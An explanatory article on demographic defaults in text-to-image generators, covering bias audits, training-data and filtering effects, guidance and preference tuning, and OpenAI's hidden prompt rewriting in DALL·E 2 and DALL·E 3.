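# Underspecified prompts, demographic defaults and hidden prompt rewriting in image generators

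## What must an image generator decide when the prompt does not say?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini now include image generators too. Prompts tend to be short, and a picture always shows more than a short text can specify. A prompt is underspecified if it leaves open something that the picture has to show, often what a person looks like. The system then fills the gap itself. Its demographic default is the mix of sexes, races, ages and other traits it produces over many requests when the prompt names none.

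The prompt "a doctor at a desk" specifies an occupation, a piece of furniture and a rough position. The generator must also choose the doctor's gender, age, skin colour, hair, build, expression and clothes, whether a patient is present, what the desk is made of, the lighting, the viewpoint, and whether the image is a photograph or a drawing. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), which studies how image models fill in such details, used a language model to write prompts that deliberately left some out. Its list of details to omit is similar: gender, age, ethnicity, hair colour, clothing colour, number of people, background, viewpoint and time of day. Hardly anyone minds which desk they get, but the choices of gender, age and ethnicity cause problems.

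### Why a sentence can stay silent

*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) starts from the observation that descriptions and pictures leave out different things. English grammar does not require a speaker to state anyone's gender, so "a boss addressing workers" is a complete description, but a photograph of the boss's face has no equivalent way to leave gender out.

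Some omissions are so ordinary that nobody notices them. People who write "a doctor" expect the doctor to be wearing clothes, for example. How to fill other gaps depends on place. "A man counting money in a car" doesn't specify the currency or which side the steering wheel is on, and "tall" means something different in Japan and in South Africa. Some choices arise only in pictures. Every picture needs a camera angle, even if the prompt doesn't mention one, and film-makers use low angles to make a subject look powerful.

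An image generator can sometimes leave vague what the prompt does not specify. Hutchinson and colleagues call this strategy "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", in which the system draws a stick figure, blurs what the text did not mention, or turns the person away from the viewer. This works well for an icon on a door but is useless to someone who asked for a portrait. Even a figure seen from behind has hair, a build and clothes, which the system must still choose.

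When a picture must show a detail that the prompt doesn't specify, the image generator has to supply it. In a position paper, Hutchinson and colleagues predicted that models would do this using correlations in their training data, and so would reproduce stereotypes. They did not measure whether this happens.

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) proposes a harsher name for the same behaviour, "attribute hallucination". The term applies when the prompt names an object without stating its attributes and the image shows an attribute that the prompt does not imply. Taken literally, this definition covers every image generated from the prompt "a doctor", because the person shown must have some specific appearance. The paper gives a more useful example, in which "a doctor" may *consistently* produce a man in a white coat. A single image like this is unremarkable, but a system that never draws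 any other kind of doctor has a default worth examining.

### From prompt to picture

DALL·E 3 is a convenient example because its stages are separate and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes most of them.

1. The user types a prompt.
2. A rewriter may change or expand it. In DALL·E 3 this is GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, which turns a vague request into a detailed one. It works under a system prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions to the language model, which the user normally does not see.
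3. A text encoder converts the resulting words into lists of numbers that the image model can use.
4. The image generator draws. DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, while the encoded text steers the result. A different random start gives a different picture from the same words.
5. An output filter checks the finished image and may block it.

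The text is checked around the second step. OpenAI applied classifiers to the messages between ChatGPT and the user and kept blocklists of terms. According to Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?*, the version sold through its Azure cloud rewrote the prompt, then applied a content filter, then generated the image.

More than one of these steps can determine the doctor's sex. If the rewriter writes "a woman in her fifties", the doctor's sex is largely determined before the image model starts, but if it adds only a window and a potted plant, the encoder and the generator together determine it. The last step can also change the proportion of men and women. If a filter blocks images of women more often than images of men, men will make up a larger share of the pictures that reach users.

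Native generators have a different design. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts DALL·E with GPT-4o's image generation, which is an autoregressive model inside ChatGPT. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before, as chat models do with text. One of OpenAI's sample pictures for the feature shows a whiteboard sketch of a single large network that models text, pixels and sound together, with a decoder that helps turn its output into an image. The sketch hints at the architecture but does not specify it. According to OpenAI, the generator can use everything GPT-4o knows, so a rewritten prompt need not first describe what a given office or century looked like.

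The industry has largely moved this way. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* lists August 17, 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for all Imagen models and directs developers to Gemini image models.

Prompts are still being rewritten. OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation for developers describes a chat model, such as GPT-5.5, that automatically revises the prompt before a separate GPT Image model draws. The documentation's example asks for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves it unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds two details the original didn't request, that both animals are cute and that the style is heartwarming. Newer products have more stages at which such details can be added. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that reasons about a basic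 prompt and can search the web before it draws. The filters also remain. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists a policy check before the request reaches the image system, a second check on all inputs, and a third on the finished picture.

### The default as a probability

All of these designs fit one formula. Write *a* for a combination of traits, say a woman of about fifty with dark skin. Then

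p(image | prompt) = Σₐ p(a | prompt) × p(image | prompt, a)

The first factor, p(a | prompt), is how often the system draws a person with those traits for that prompt. The second is the distribution of pictures it draws given those traits, with their different desks, poses and lighting. Multiplying the two factors and summing over all combinations of traits gives the full distribution of images for the prompt.

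This is the law of total probability, so it holds for any image generator, whether a diffusion model, a native generator or another kind, provided that the list of combinations includes an entry for "cannot tell". Any system that draws people therefore has some p(a | prompt), whether or not anyone chose it. A developer who adds nothing to the prompt still ships the distribution that resulted from training. The formula does not determine which distribution would be a good one.

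The formula can be used to calculate the effect of an intervention. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a generator given "a doctor" draws a man nine times in ten and a woman otherwise, and that a rewriter adds "female" to half of all such requests. If the image model always draws a woman for the altered requests, women appear in 55 per cent of the images, because they make up all of the altered half and a tenth of the other. If it draws a woman for only four in five of the altered requests, the share is 45 per cent. The result depends on both the rewriter and the image model, so a developer who knows only the rewriting rule cannot predict it.

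Filters can also change the demographic mix. Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of men and women, and a filter against sexual content wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the images of women and 2 per cent of the images of men. Out of 100 images, 45 of women and 49 of men remain, so the share of women falls to 48 per cent. Such unequal blocking is plausible because OpenAI found that early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images that nobody had requested, most noticeably of women.

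To estimate p(a | prompt), researchers send the same prompt many times and sort the results. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which tests the image model Qwen-Image, uses two vision-language models as judges, and each labels an image with one of two attributes or "neither". The *default rate* is the share of images from a neutral prompt that show the stereotyped attribute. The benchmark then names the attribute in the prompt, and the *success rate* is the share of images that show it. A model with a skewed default may still follow instructions. It could draw nearly all doctors as men when the prompt doesn't specify gender, yet draw a woman whenever the prompt asks for one. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) uses a similar contrast in its prompts, such as "an accountant" and "Male accountant".

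The judges sort the images by appearance. A generated doctor has no sex or ancestry beyond what the image suggests, so every such statistic describes how a person or a model classified the picture.

### Open, fixed by the user, fixed by context

Whether images should vary in a trait depends on the prompt. "A doctor" leaves sex and race open, so several values of each are acceptable. "A white veterinarian" places an explicit constraint on race, so p(a | prompt) should be close to 1 for the stated value. "The US Founding Fathers" mentions neither sex nor race, but context fixes both, because the phrase refers to particular men whose appearance is a matter of historical record.

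Writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) distinguished prompts that leave demographics open from prompts that specify or imply them, which the company's Gemini assistant had failed to do reliably in February 2024. He wrote that someone who asks for football players may want a range of people, but that someone who asks for a white veterinarian with a dog, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

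A prompt is harder to handle when only its context implies a trait. Neither "a doctor" nor "the Founding Fathers" contains a word for race, so a rule that adds variety whenever a prompt mentions people without naming their race will treat both the same way. To tell them apart, the system must know who the Founding Fathers were and apply that knowledge when processing the prompt. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), which introduces a test called DivBench, reports that models do better when the wording states the trait, as in "firewoman", than when they have to infer it, as with "pope".

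The GPT-4o addendum describes a test with prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which the expected traits do not vary at all. But if a user specifies traits that conflict with the context, OpenAI expects the model to follow the user, even if the result is historically inaccurate. So under this rule, the model should depict the Founding Fathers as Black women if a user asks for that.

These labels apply to traits more than to whole prompts. "A white veterinarian" specifies race but leaves sex and age open. Context can also narrow a choice, as in "a doctor in Lagos", which makes some appearances much more likely than others but rules out very few.

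What a user specifies about one person can also affect a trait left open for another, and the effect can differ between groups. OpenAI gave DALL·E 3 a concert scene with a woman playing the violin, her race unstated, next to a male guitarist. The violinist tended to look Asian when the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, but she did not take on his race when it described him as African.

### One image and a batch

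A picture of one doctor shows one sex, one age and one skin colour, so it cannot be balanced or skewed. It reveals almost nothing about the system that made it, because a generator that always draws men and one that draws men half the time can produce the same image. In *DefaultShift* (2026), which covers colours as well as people, each image looked plausible, and the concentration on a few values appeared only across repeated samples.

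Small batches are not much better evidence. If a generator draws men and women equally often and each image is independent, four pictures of a doctor will all show the same sex one time in eight, so a user who sees four men cannot conclude that the generator favors men.

Testers therefore generate more images from each prompt. OpenAI sampled each prompt 20 times for GPT-4o and counted the prompts that gave more than one value of a trait. This count is lenient because a single exception is enough. A generator that draws women only 5 per cent of the time would still show at least one woman in 20 images about 64 per cent of the time. The addendum also reports how even the mix is, which shows this kind of skew.

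When a prompt is ambiguous, an image generator can return a varied set of pictures and let the user choose. Hutchinson and colleagues call this "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out". A request for "a boss", for example, would return pictures showing many different people. They thought this generally more workable than vague pictures, but acknowledged that someone still has to decide which possibilities belong in the set and how to measure its variety. Imagen's interface suited this approach. Google's *Use prompt rewriter* lists four images as the default, and each can have its own rewritten prompt, so the four prompts could in principle describe four different people. A single picture of a group can also show a variety of people.

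Later products make this harder. Gemini's image models always return a single picture, and Google advises developers who want several to run the request in a loop. OpenAI's programming interface also returns one image by default, according to its *Image generation* guide, though developers can request more. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can make several pictures from one prompt in its thinking mode. When a user asks for a doctor and gets only one picture, they have no alternatives to choose from. Any variety in the system's output is then spread across separate requests, mostly from different people who don't see each other's pictures.

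## Who appears when nobody intervenes, and why?

Open models, which anyone can download and run, show demographic defaults most clearly because the tester controls every step between the prompt and the picture. A closed product returns an image without showing whether a rewriter changed the prompt first. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), an audit of 27 systems, covered both kinds. The researchers ran the open models at their default settings with fixed random seeds, but had to test the closed ones as their developers had deployed them. Results for a closed system therefore describe the whole product, including any interventions.

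### How to measure a default

An audit starts with a prompt template. In *DALL-Eval*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) inserted 83 professions into "a person who works as a ..." and generated nine images for each. They used BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, to classify each person's appearance as male or female. For skin colour, they used software that estimates the lighting before measuring the face, because dim light makes anyone's skin look darker, and matched the result to one of the ten tones on the Monk scale.

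Normalised entropy condenses the labels for one prompt into a single number:

H = −(Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k

Here pᵢ is the share of images that show group i, and k is the number of groups the tester counts. If nine of ten doctors are men, H = −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) / log 2, or about 0.47. Ten men score 0, and an even split between men and women scores 1. The curve is flat near the top, so seven men and three women still score 0.88. Nine women and one man also score 0.47, so you can't tell from the score which group is scarce. The score also depends on k. Images split evenly between two racial groups score 1 if the tester counts only those two, but 0.39 if the tester counts six.

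For GPT-4o, OpenAI counted the share of prompts that yield more than one demographic group. This share rises with the number of images generated per prompt. If a generator shows women 10 per cent of the time, a prompt has a 65 per cent chance of showing both sexes in ten images and an 88 per cent chance in twenty. Two audits are therefore comparable on this measure only if they generated the same number of images per prompt.

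The result also depends on whether the tester scores each occupation separately. A generator that draws every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman would have an entropy of 1 if the tester pooled the two jobs, but 0 if the tester scored each job and then averaged the scores. Cho and colleagues found that the models minDALL-E and Karlo had similar overall averages, −0.25 and −0.22, on a scale from −1 (all men) to +1 (all women). But Karlo drew all nine engineers as men and all nine library assistants as women, while minDALL-E mixed the sexes more within each job.

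Cho and colleagues measured this with mean absolute deviation, which for two groups is the distance of each group's share from one half and runs from 0 to 0.5. Stable Diffusion scored 0.36, Karlo 0.35 and minDALL-E 0.20. A score of 0.36 is equivalent to a split of about 86 to 14 in one direction or the other. With only nine images per prompt, a generator that drew men and women with equal probability would average about 0.14 by chance, so minDALL-E's score is closer to balance than it looks.

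These numbers depend on how accurately the images were labelled. In their tests on real photographs, Cho and colleagues found that BLIP-2 labelled gender correctly 82 per cent of the time and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, only 66 per cent. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used CLIP, citing accuracy above 95 per cent on a different set of faces. Both teams counted only two genders. Seshadri and colleagues discarded any image for which CLIP gave a probability below 0.9, which removes blurred faces but may also remove people whose appearance fits neither category well.

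Race is even harder to measure. Cho and colleagues measured skin tone instead, because race is a social category that can't be read from a face. Skin tone is a more defensible but narrower measure, since people of quite different ancestry can share a tone.

### The audits of 2022 and 2023

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of ten occupations, with the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the occupation. To label the faces by gender and race, they took photographs of real people who had stated their own, averaged CLIP's numerical representations of the photographs in each group, and assigned each generated face to the group with the nearest average. They then compared the results with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

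By this method, 99 per cent of the software developers in the images were white, compared with 56 per cent of software developers in the United States. Every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was a woman. Most of the cooks were non-white and most of the chefs were white, although in the US workforce cooks are more likely than chefs to be white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and the researchers concluded that the images reflect a job's prestige as well as its demographics. Prompts for objects also had defaults. When the prompt asked for a front door without naming a place, 99 per cent of the images most resembled those generated when the prompt specified North America.

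The 99 per cent figure should be read with caution, partly because the method offered only three racial categories (white, Black and Asian), so a face that looked Latino or Middle Eastern had to go into one of them. CLIP is also a component of Stable Diffusion. Cho and colleagues, who measured skin tone instead, found hardly any difference between professions. Stable Diffusion's images of judges averaged 5.0 on the ten-point scale and those of miners 5.6, and very light and very dark skin was rare everywhere. Averages can hide variation, but the two audits disagree about whether skin colour varies with profession.

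In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues studied generated images without assigning a race or gender to the people in them. They first generated 2,040 images from prompts that varied the stated ethnicity and gender, such as a Black woman at work, and used software to group them into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then used each of three systems to generate 210 images for each of 146 professions, and matched each image to the cluster it most resembled. Four in ten matched a cluster made up mostly of images from prompts for white or Latino men, or for men of no stated ethnicity.

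The table shows how often the images fell into clusters associated with the word "woman". It groups the professions into fifths by the share of their US workers who are women.

| Professions | Women among US workers (%) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (%) | Stable Diffusion 2 (%) | DALL·E 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
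| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

These percentages only approximate the share of women, because a picture of a woman can fall into another cluster. Jobs held mostly by women come out slightly less female than they are in the workforce, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of exaggerated stereotypes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 roughly matches the workforce in jobs held mostly by one sex but shows too few women in more mixed jobs, while DALL·E 2 shows too few women throughout. Black people are also underrepresented. In the professions where they make up 22.1 per cent of US workers, the clusters associated with "Black" hold 16.8 per cent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images and 4.5 per cent of DALL·E 2's.

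The choice of jobs probably explains part of the disagreement with Bianchi and colleagues. They picked ten occupations, including several that earlier studies had used or that have large known imbalances, while Luccioni and colleagues used 146.

Journalists brought the subject to a wider public. Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023) interviewed the people who produced a Bloomberg News analysis of Stable Diffusion and reported its main conclusion, that AI amplifies bias as well as replicating it.

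### Open models since then

Later audits suggest that balance by sex has improved more than racial diversity. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight open models and found that all except the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5, were fairly balanced by sex but did poorly on racial diversity. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), which examined ten images per model for each of 12 occupations, still found gender skews, and light skin dominated in most of the occupations.

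*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of one model family. Across 8,000 images of people at work, the share who looked white rose from 56.7 per cent in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62.0 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The rise is small, and the authors left a full statistical analysis of race for later work, but the figures do rule out the idea that the models became more racially varied as a side effect of getting better. Over all four models, 59 per cent of people looked white, about 16 per cent Asian, 10 per cent Black, 9 per cent Middle Eastern, 6 per cent Latino and under 1 per cent Indian. Those shares give a normalised entropy of about 0.70, which sounds respectable even though one group is almost absent.

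Engineers looked white in only 50.5 per cent of these images, well below the overall average, largely because the classifier labelled more people in technical jobs as Asian. Bianchi and colleagues' figure for software developers was 99 per cent. The two studies used different models, prompts, jobs and lists of categories, and it's hard to say how much of the gap each difference accounts for.

*BAFIS* (2026) reports the most favourable results for the models. It compared their output with German employment statistics for 2024 and found no more gender bias than in the real workforce. In technical and engineering jobs, the output of all but one model skewed less towards men than the German workforce does. FLUX.1-dev, a popular open model, even tended to draw women. English prompts produced more gender bias than German ones.

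So open models no longer reliably depict "a doctor" as a man, though they still default to light skin. However, the evidence lags behind current models, since the newest of the eight models in *BiasIG* dates from early 2024.

### What captions leave out

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images from the web. If most of the engineers pictured in it are men, a generator that reproduces its proportions will draw most engineers as men. Bloomberg makes the stronger claim that generators worsen the imbalance.

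Seshadri and colleagues tested this against the training data itself. For 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training images whose captions named the job, and generated 500 images for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". Their measure of amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. Averaged over jobs and prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out at 12.57 points, which looks like strong amplification.

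But the captions differ from the prompts, because people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, captions stated the gender of 68 per cent of the female mechanics and 30 per cent of the male ones. Suppose women make up 20 per cent of all the pictured mechanics (an invented figure). They would then make up only about 10 per cent of the mechanics whose captions don't state a gender. A model trained on these captions learns that "mechanic" on its own nearly always goes with a man.

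When Seshadri and colleagues counted only captions without gender words, amplification fell to 8.66 points. When they instead chose the captions worded most like the prompts, it fell to 6.76, and when they did both, it fell to 4.35. For engineers, 10 per cent of the images captioned without gender words showed women, the same share as in the model's output.

They also reversed the comparison by using the training captions as prompts, which left a difference of 0.68 points. This is a lower bound, because more than half the captions state a gender, which the model only has to follow. For captions that don't state one, the difference was 2.05 points.

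After both corrections, 8.72 points of amplification remained with the template "A portrait photo of", but only 1.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, remained with "A photo of the face of". Wording can also change which gender appears more often. Prompts for a portrait photo of an attorney usually produced a man, while prompts for an attorney at work usually produced a woman. An audit that uses a single template can therefore mislead in either direction.

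For these early models, most of the apparent amplification comes from comparing the wrong captions with the prompts. The models mostly reproduce the imbalance in their training data rather than exaggerate it, but a user who types "an engineer" still gets a woman one time in ten. This finding also does not address how the images compare with the real workforce, which is the question Bianchi and colleagues asked. As a remedy, Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type.

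They could not isolate the text encoder's contribution, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect CLIP's training data. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) examined the encoder's output. It compared prompts that named no gender with masculine and feminine versions of the same prompts, in the encoded text, during denoising and in the finished image. It found the same imbalance at all three stages in three versions of Stable Diffusion, and concluded that gender bias starts in the encoded text. The comparison shows that the imbalance is present before the image model begins, but not whether removing it from the encoded text would remove it from the picture.

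### Filters that remove more women than men

Developers also change the data before training. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images. It set them to catch nearly all such images and accepted many false positives. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the collection, and most of the removed images were harmless.

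To test the effect of filtering the training data, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more men than women, while the filtered version generated almost only men. Because the two versions differed only in the filter, this is unusually good evidence that filtering caused the change.

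OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent. OpenAI suspected this was because the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often than men and because the classifiers were biased. It gave the same two reasons again for DALL·E 3.

If the two words had been equally common before these cuts, "woman" would still make up about 48 per cent of the total after them, which seems far too small a change to explain a boardroom without women. The filters may have removed women unevenly across contexts, or later stages may have magnified a small shift, but OpenAI's figures don't show which.

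The company's fix was to give some of the remaining images more weight. A second classifier estimated how likely an image was to come from the unfiltered data instead of the filtered data. If that probability is 0.8, images of this kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so the image counts four times in training:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

With these weights, the changes for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1 per cent in either direction, and the model again behaved much like the unfiltered one. OpenAI aimed only to undo the harm done by the filter, so the original surplus of male CEOs remained.

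### Guidance

A later stage that can magnify a small imbalance is guidance, a setting that makes diffusion models follow the prompt more closely. At every denoising step, the model predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The software then pushes the result further in the direction of the difference:

prediction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

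At w = 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt, so guidance is off. Higher values exaggerate whatever distinguishes pictures of, say, engineers from pictures in general. If men appear more often in pictures of engineers than in pictures in general, higher values exaggerate that difference too.

Suppose a model draws men and women equally often with no prompt, and three men for every woman when the prompt is "an engineer". In an idealised calculation, guidance of strength w raises that ratio to the power w. The model then draws nine men for every woman at w = 2 and 27 at w = 3, so the share of men rises from 75 per cent to 90 and then 96 per cent. Real generators follow this only loosely.

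*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) tested the effect on coloured digits, where the authors knew exactly how often each digit was red in training. With guidance off, the generated shares were within 2 percentage points of the training shares. The gap widened as guidance rose, with most of the increase at the low end of the scale. The paper's tests on text-to-image models left out the lowest settings, where image quality degrades, so only the digit test covered the full range.

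With a guide trained on data that had the opposite colour bias, the same diffusion model amplified bias in the opposite direction. So guidance doesn't inherently favour majorities, and it could in principle push towards a minority.

This seems to conflict with Seshadri and colleagues, who found almost no amplification when they used training captions as prompts. The results probably differ because captions are detailed. A model draws a "muscular bearded athlete" as a man with or without guidance, so guidance has little to exaggerate. It should have the most effect on the short, vague prompts that people actually type, although neither paper tests this directly.

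Other settings may also matter. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) varied the sampling settings of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and tracked the gender of the lawyers it drew. The paper did not measure amplification over LAION, because of the mismatch between captions and prompts. Its approach treats a default as belonging to a model together with its settings, so two people who download the same file may see different gender mixes if their settings differ.

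### Tuning on what people like

After the main training, developers often tune a generator to produce pictures people prefer. They collect people's choices between images and train a reward model to give higher scores to images people are likely to choose. They then adjust the generator until its pictures score higher, using the score as a proxy for what users want.

A small preference in the score can move a default a long way. A common form of this tuning has the ideal result

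new p(image) ∝ old p(image) × exp(score / β)

where β controls how closely the tuned model must stay to the original. If pictures of women score higher than pictures of men by an amount equal to β, the odds of a woman rise by a factor of 2.7, and an even split becomes 73 per cent women. If the gap is twice β, the figure is 88 per cent. The harder a developer tunes, the smaller β is, and the closer the output gets to whichever group scores best.

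*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) gave reward models images that differed mainly in race or gender presentation and found that each model consistently favoured certain groups. Optimising images for a higher score made the people in them more demographically similar and more sexualised. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video generators, looked for the source of such bias in the human choices used to train reward models. It analysed gender and ethnicity bias in those choices, then tested how far the reward models carried it over by having them score images of men and women of different ethnicities doing the same thing, such as baking.

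Attractiveness also plays a part. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that four preference-trained reward models gave higher scores to attractive faces. The controls were CLIP and an aesthetics predictor, neither of which was trained on human preference data. Many of the preference models began as copies of CLIP, and the authors suggest that the bias appears only with preference training. ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the least weight on personal taste, showed less of the bias. The authors concede that their edited test images may be of better quality for some traits than for others, which would raise the scores for reasons other than attractiveness.

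These experiments measure scores and optimised images, so they don't show how far tuning changed the mix of doctors in any released product. Luccioni and colleagues found a hint of such an effect in an earlier generation of models. They tested 11 further models, all built on Stable Diffusion, and found that diversity varied with how each developer had adapted the base model.

Preference data also has a problem that better raters would not fix. Raters compare individual pictures and pick the nicer one, so their choices don't penalize a generator for drawing the same kind of person every time. A friendly young woman in a white coat may be a good answer to "a doctor" in each comparison, even if the generator draws her in all of a hundred images.

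## How does a system rewrite a prompt without the user seeing it?

Training data, guidance and preference tuning all act on the image model itself, so changing its defaults through them requires training or tuning it again. It is much easier to change the prompt instead, as OpenAI did in DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. OpenAI removed both from its API in May 2026, according to Notebookcheck, but by then users and researchers had saved enough evidence to show roughly how the method worked.

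### The words on the sign

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's images of people better reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving race or gender. Early users had flagged biased images during a limited preview. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

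The figure is hard to interpret because the announcement did not give the percentages behind it. If it compares two percentages, at most about 8 per cent of users can have called the earlier images diverse, since twelve times a higher percentage would exceed 100. The later percentage could be almost anything. The evaluation recorded users' impressions of variety, which don't show whether the images matched the world's population.

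OpenAI did not explain the technique. Offert and Phan (2024) point out in *A sign that spells* that users could only assume the company had improved how it sampled images or had found a way to correct the model. On the same day, Twitter user Andy Baio posted a test that suggested a simpler method, adding words to users' prompts. His prompt was only "a sign that spells", and DALL·E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian".

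An unfinished prompt can reveal words that the system adds. If the system adds "black" to the end of "a person holding a sign that says", the image model receives "a person holding a sign that says black". The model may also paint the word on the sign, because nothing marks it as a description of the person. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got such a picture, of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". His request for a stick figure in front of a sign produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE", which suggests that the system could add two traits at once.

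Chance is a poor explanation for these results, because random lettering is unlikely to keep producing words for race and sex. Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless the prompt supplies it. Some later examples are less clear. In October 2023, Offert and Phan asked for a lawyer holding such a sign and got garbled letters, which they read as "East Asia". The signs are still good evidence that the system added words, but we can't tell from them how often it did so, because people share the striking pictures and not the others.

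An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the system modified prompts that were "underspecified". If a prompt described a generic person without a race or gender, the system added both, "with weights based on the world's population". The company declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) openly describes a similar method. The researchers placed GPT-4 between the user and Stable Diffusion XL. GPT-4 answered four questions about each prompt: whether it included a profession, who was practising it, whether the text named a country, nationality, race or ethnicity, and what the subject's gender was. If race or gender was missing, the system inserted one at random. None of the four questions covers whether the context already determines race or gender. "A medieval blacksmith" has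 a profession but no stated race, so the system would insert a random one.

### Why DALL·E 3 needed longer prompts

DALL·E 3 followed in October 2023, and its rewriter did much more than add a word or two, partly for a reason unrelated to demographics. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues explain that captions from the web often leave out the background, the colours and the positions of objects, and are sometimes wrong. They therefore trained a model to write long, detailed captions. They then trained DALL·E 3 on a mixture of 95 per cent synthetic captions and 5 per cent original ones.

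This made the image model better at following detailed descriptions, but it also made short prompts unlike most of its training captions, and image models tend to do badly on unfamiliar input. Seshadri and colleagues had suggested making training captions more like users' prompts. OpenAI instead had GPT-4 expand users' prompts so that they were more like the training captions.

Expanding the prompts in DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, raised the share of DALL·E 3's pictures judged correct from 70.4 to 81.0 per cent. The judge was a version of GPT-4 that can read images. Betker and colleagues found that the same expanded prompts raised DALL·E 2's score by only 3.4 points and Stable Diffusion XL's by 4.2, which fits the explanation that DALL·E 3 depended on long prompts. GPT-4 was no better than chance at some tasks, such as counting objects, so the exact percentages matter less than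 the difference between models.

Expanding a prompt to improve quality can also determine what a person looks like. The published instructions for GPT-4 include a sample request for "a man holding a sword", which the sample answer turns into "a pale figure with long white hair" in a dark forest. The paleness is a vivid detail rather than an attempt at diversity, but it decides a trait that the user had left open.

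A rewriter can also introduce stereotypes this way. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined the prompts that OpenAI's rewriter produced for pictures of people from various countries doing everyday activities. The rewritten prompts averaged nearly four sentences and frequently specified gender, race, ethnicity and age. For some activities, they also often included the word "traditional", which was not in the original prompts. The study treats this as evidence that rewriting may add cultural elements to images, though the generator might have drawn some of them anyway.

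### Grounding people with specific traits

OpenAI also had a demographic reason for rewriting prompts. It gave an early version of DALL·E 3 to a small group of alpha testers and found that the people in their images tended to be white, young and female. Earlier audits had found male engineers and chief executives, but those audits used lists of occupations as prompts and the testers did not. In response to the alpha test, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to describe people in more varied ways.

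OpenAI calls this "grounding". A grounded prompt has enough detail that the image model relies less on its own associations. The system is supposed to transform a prompt only if it is ungrounded. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT turned "A portrait of a veterinarian" into several different scenes. The veterinarians are more varied with the tuned instructions.

OpenAI tested several ways of doing this. ChatGPT always wrote the first version of the prompt, under either the original system prompt or one tuned to reduce bias. In some configurations, a second language model then rewrote ChatGPT's version. Here are the scores:

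| ChatGPT's system prompt | No second model | GPT-4 as second model | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 with the tuned system prompt and no second model. This configuration scored 64.0, a gain of 3.2 points from tuning, while the best configuration would have gained 16.3. OpenAI says it made this choice because of latency, performance and user experience. A second model has to run before the image generator can start, so every user would wait longer.

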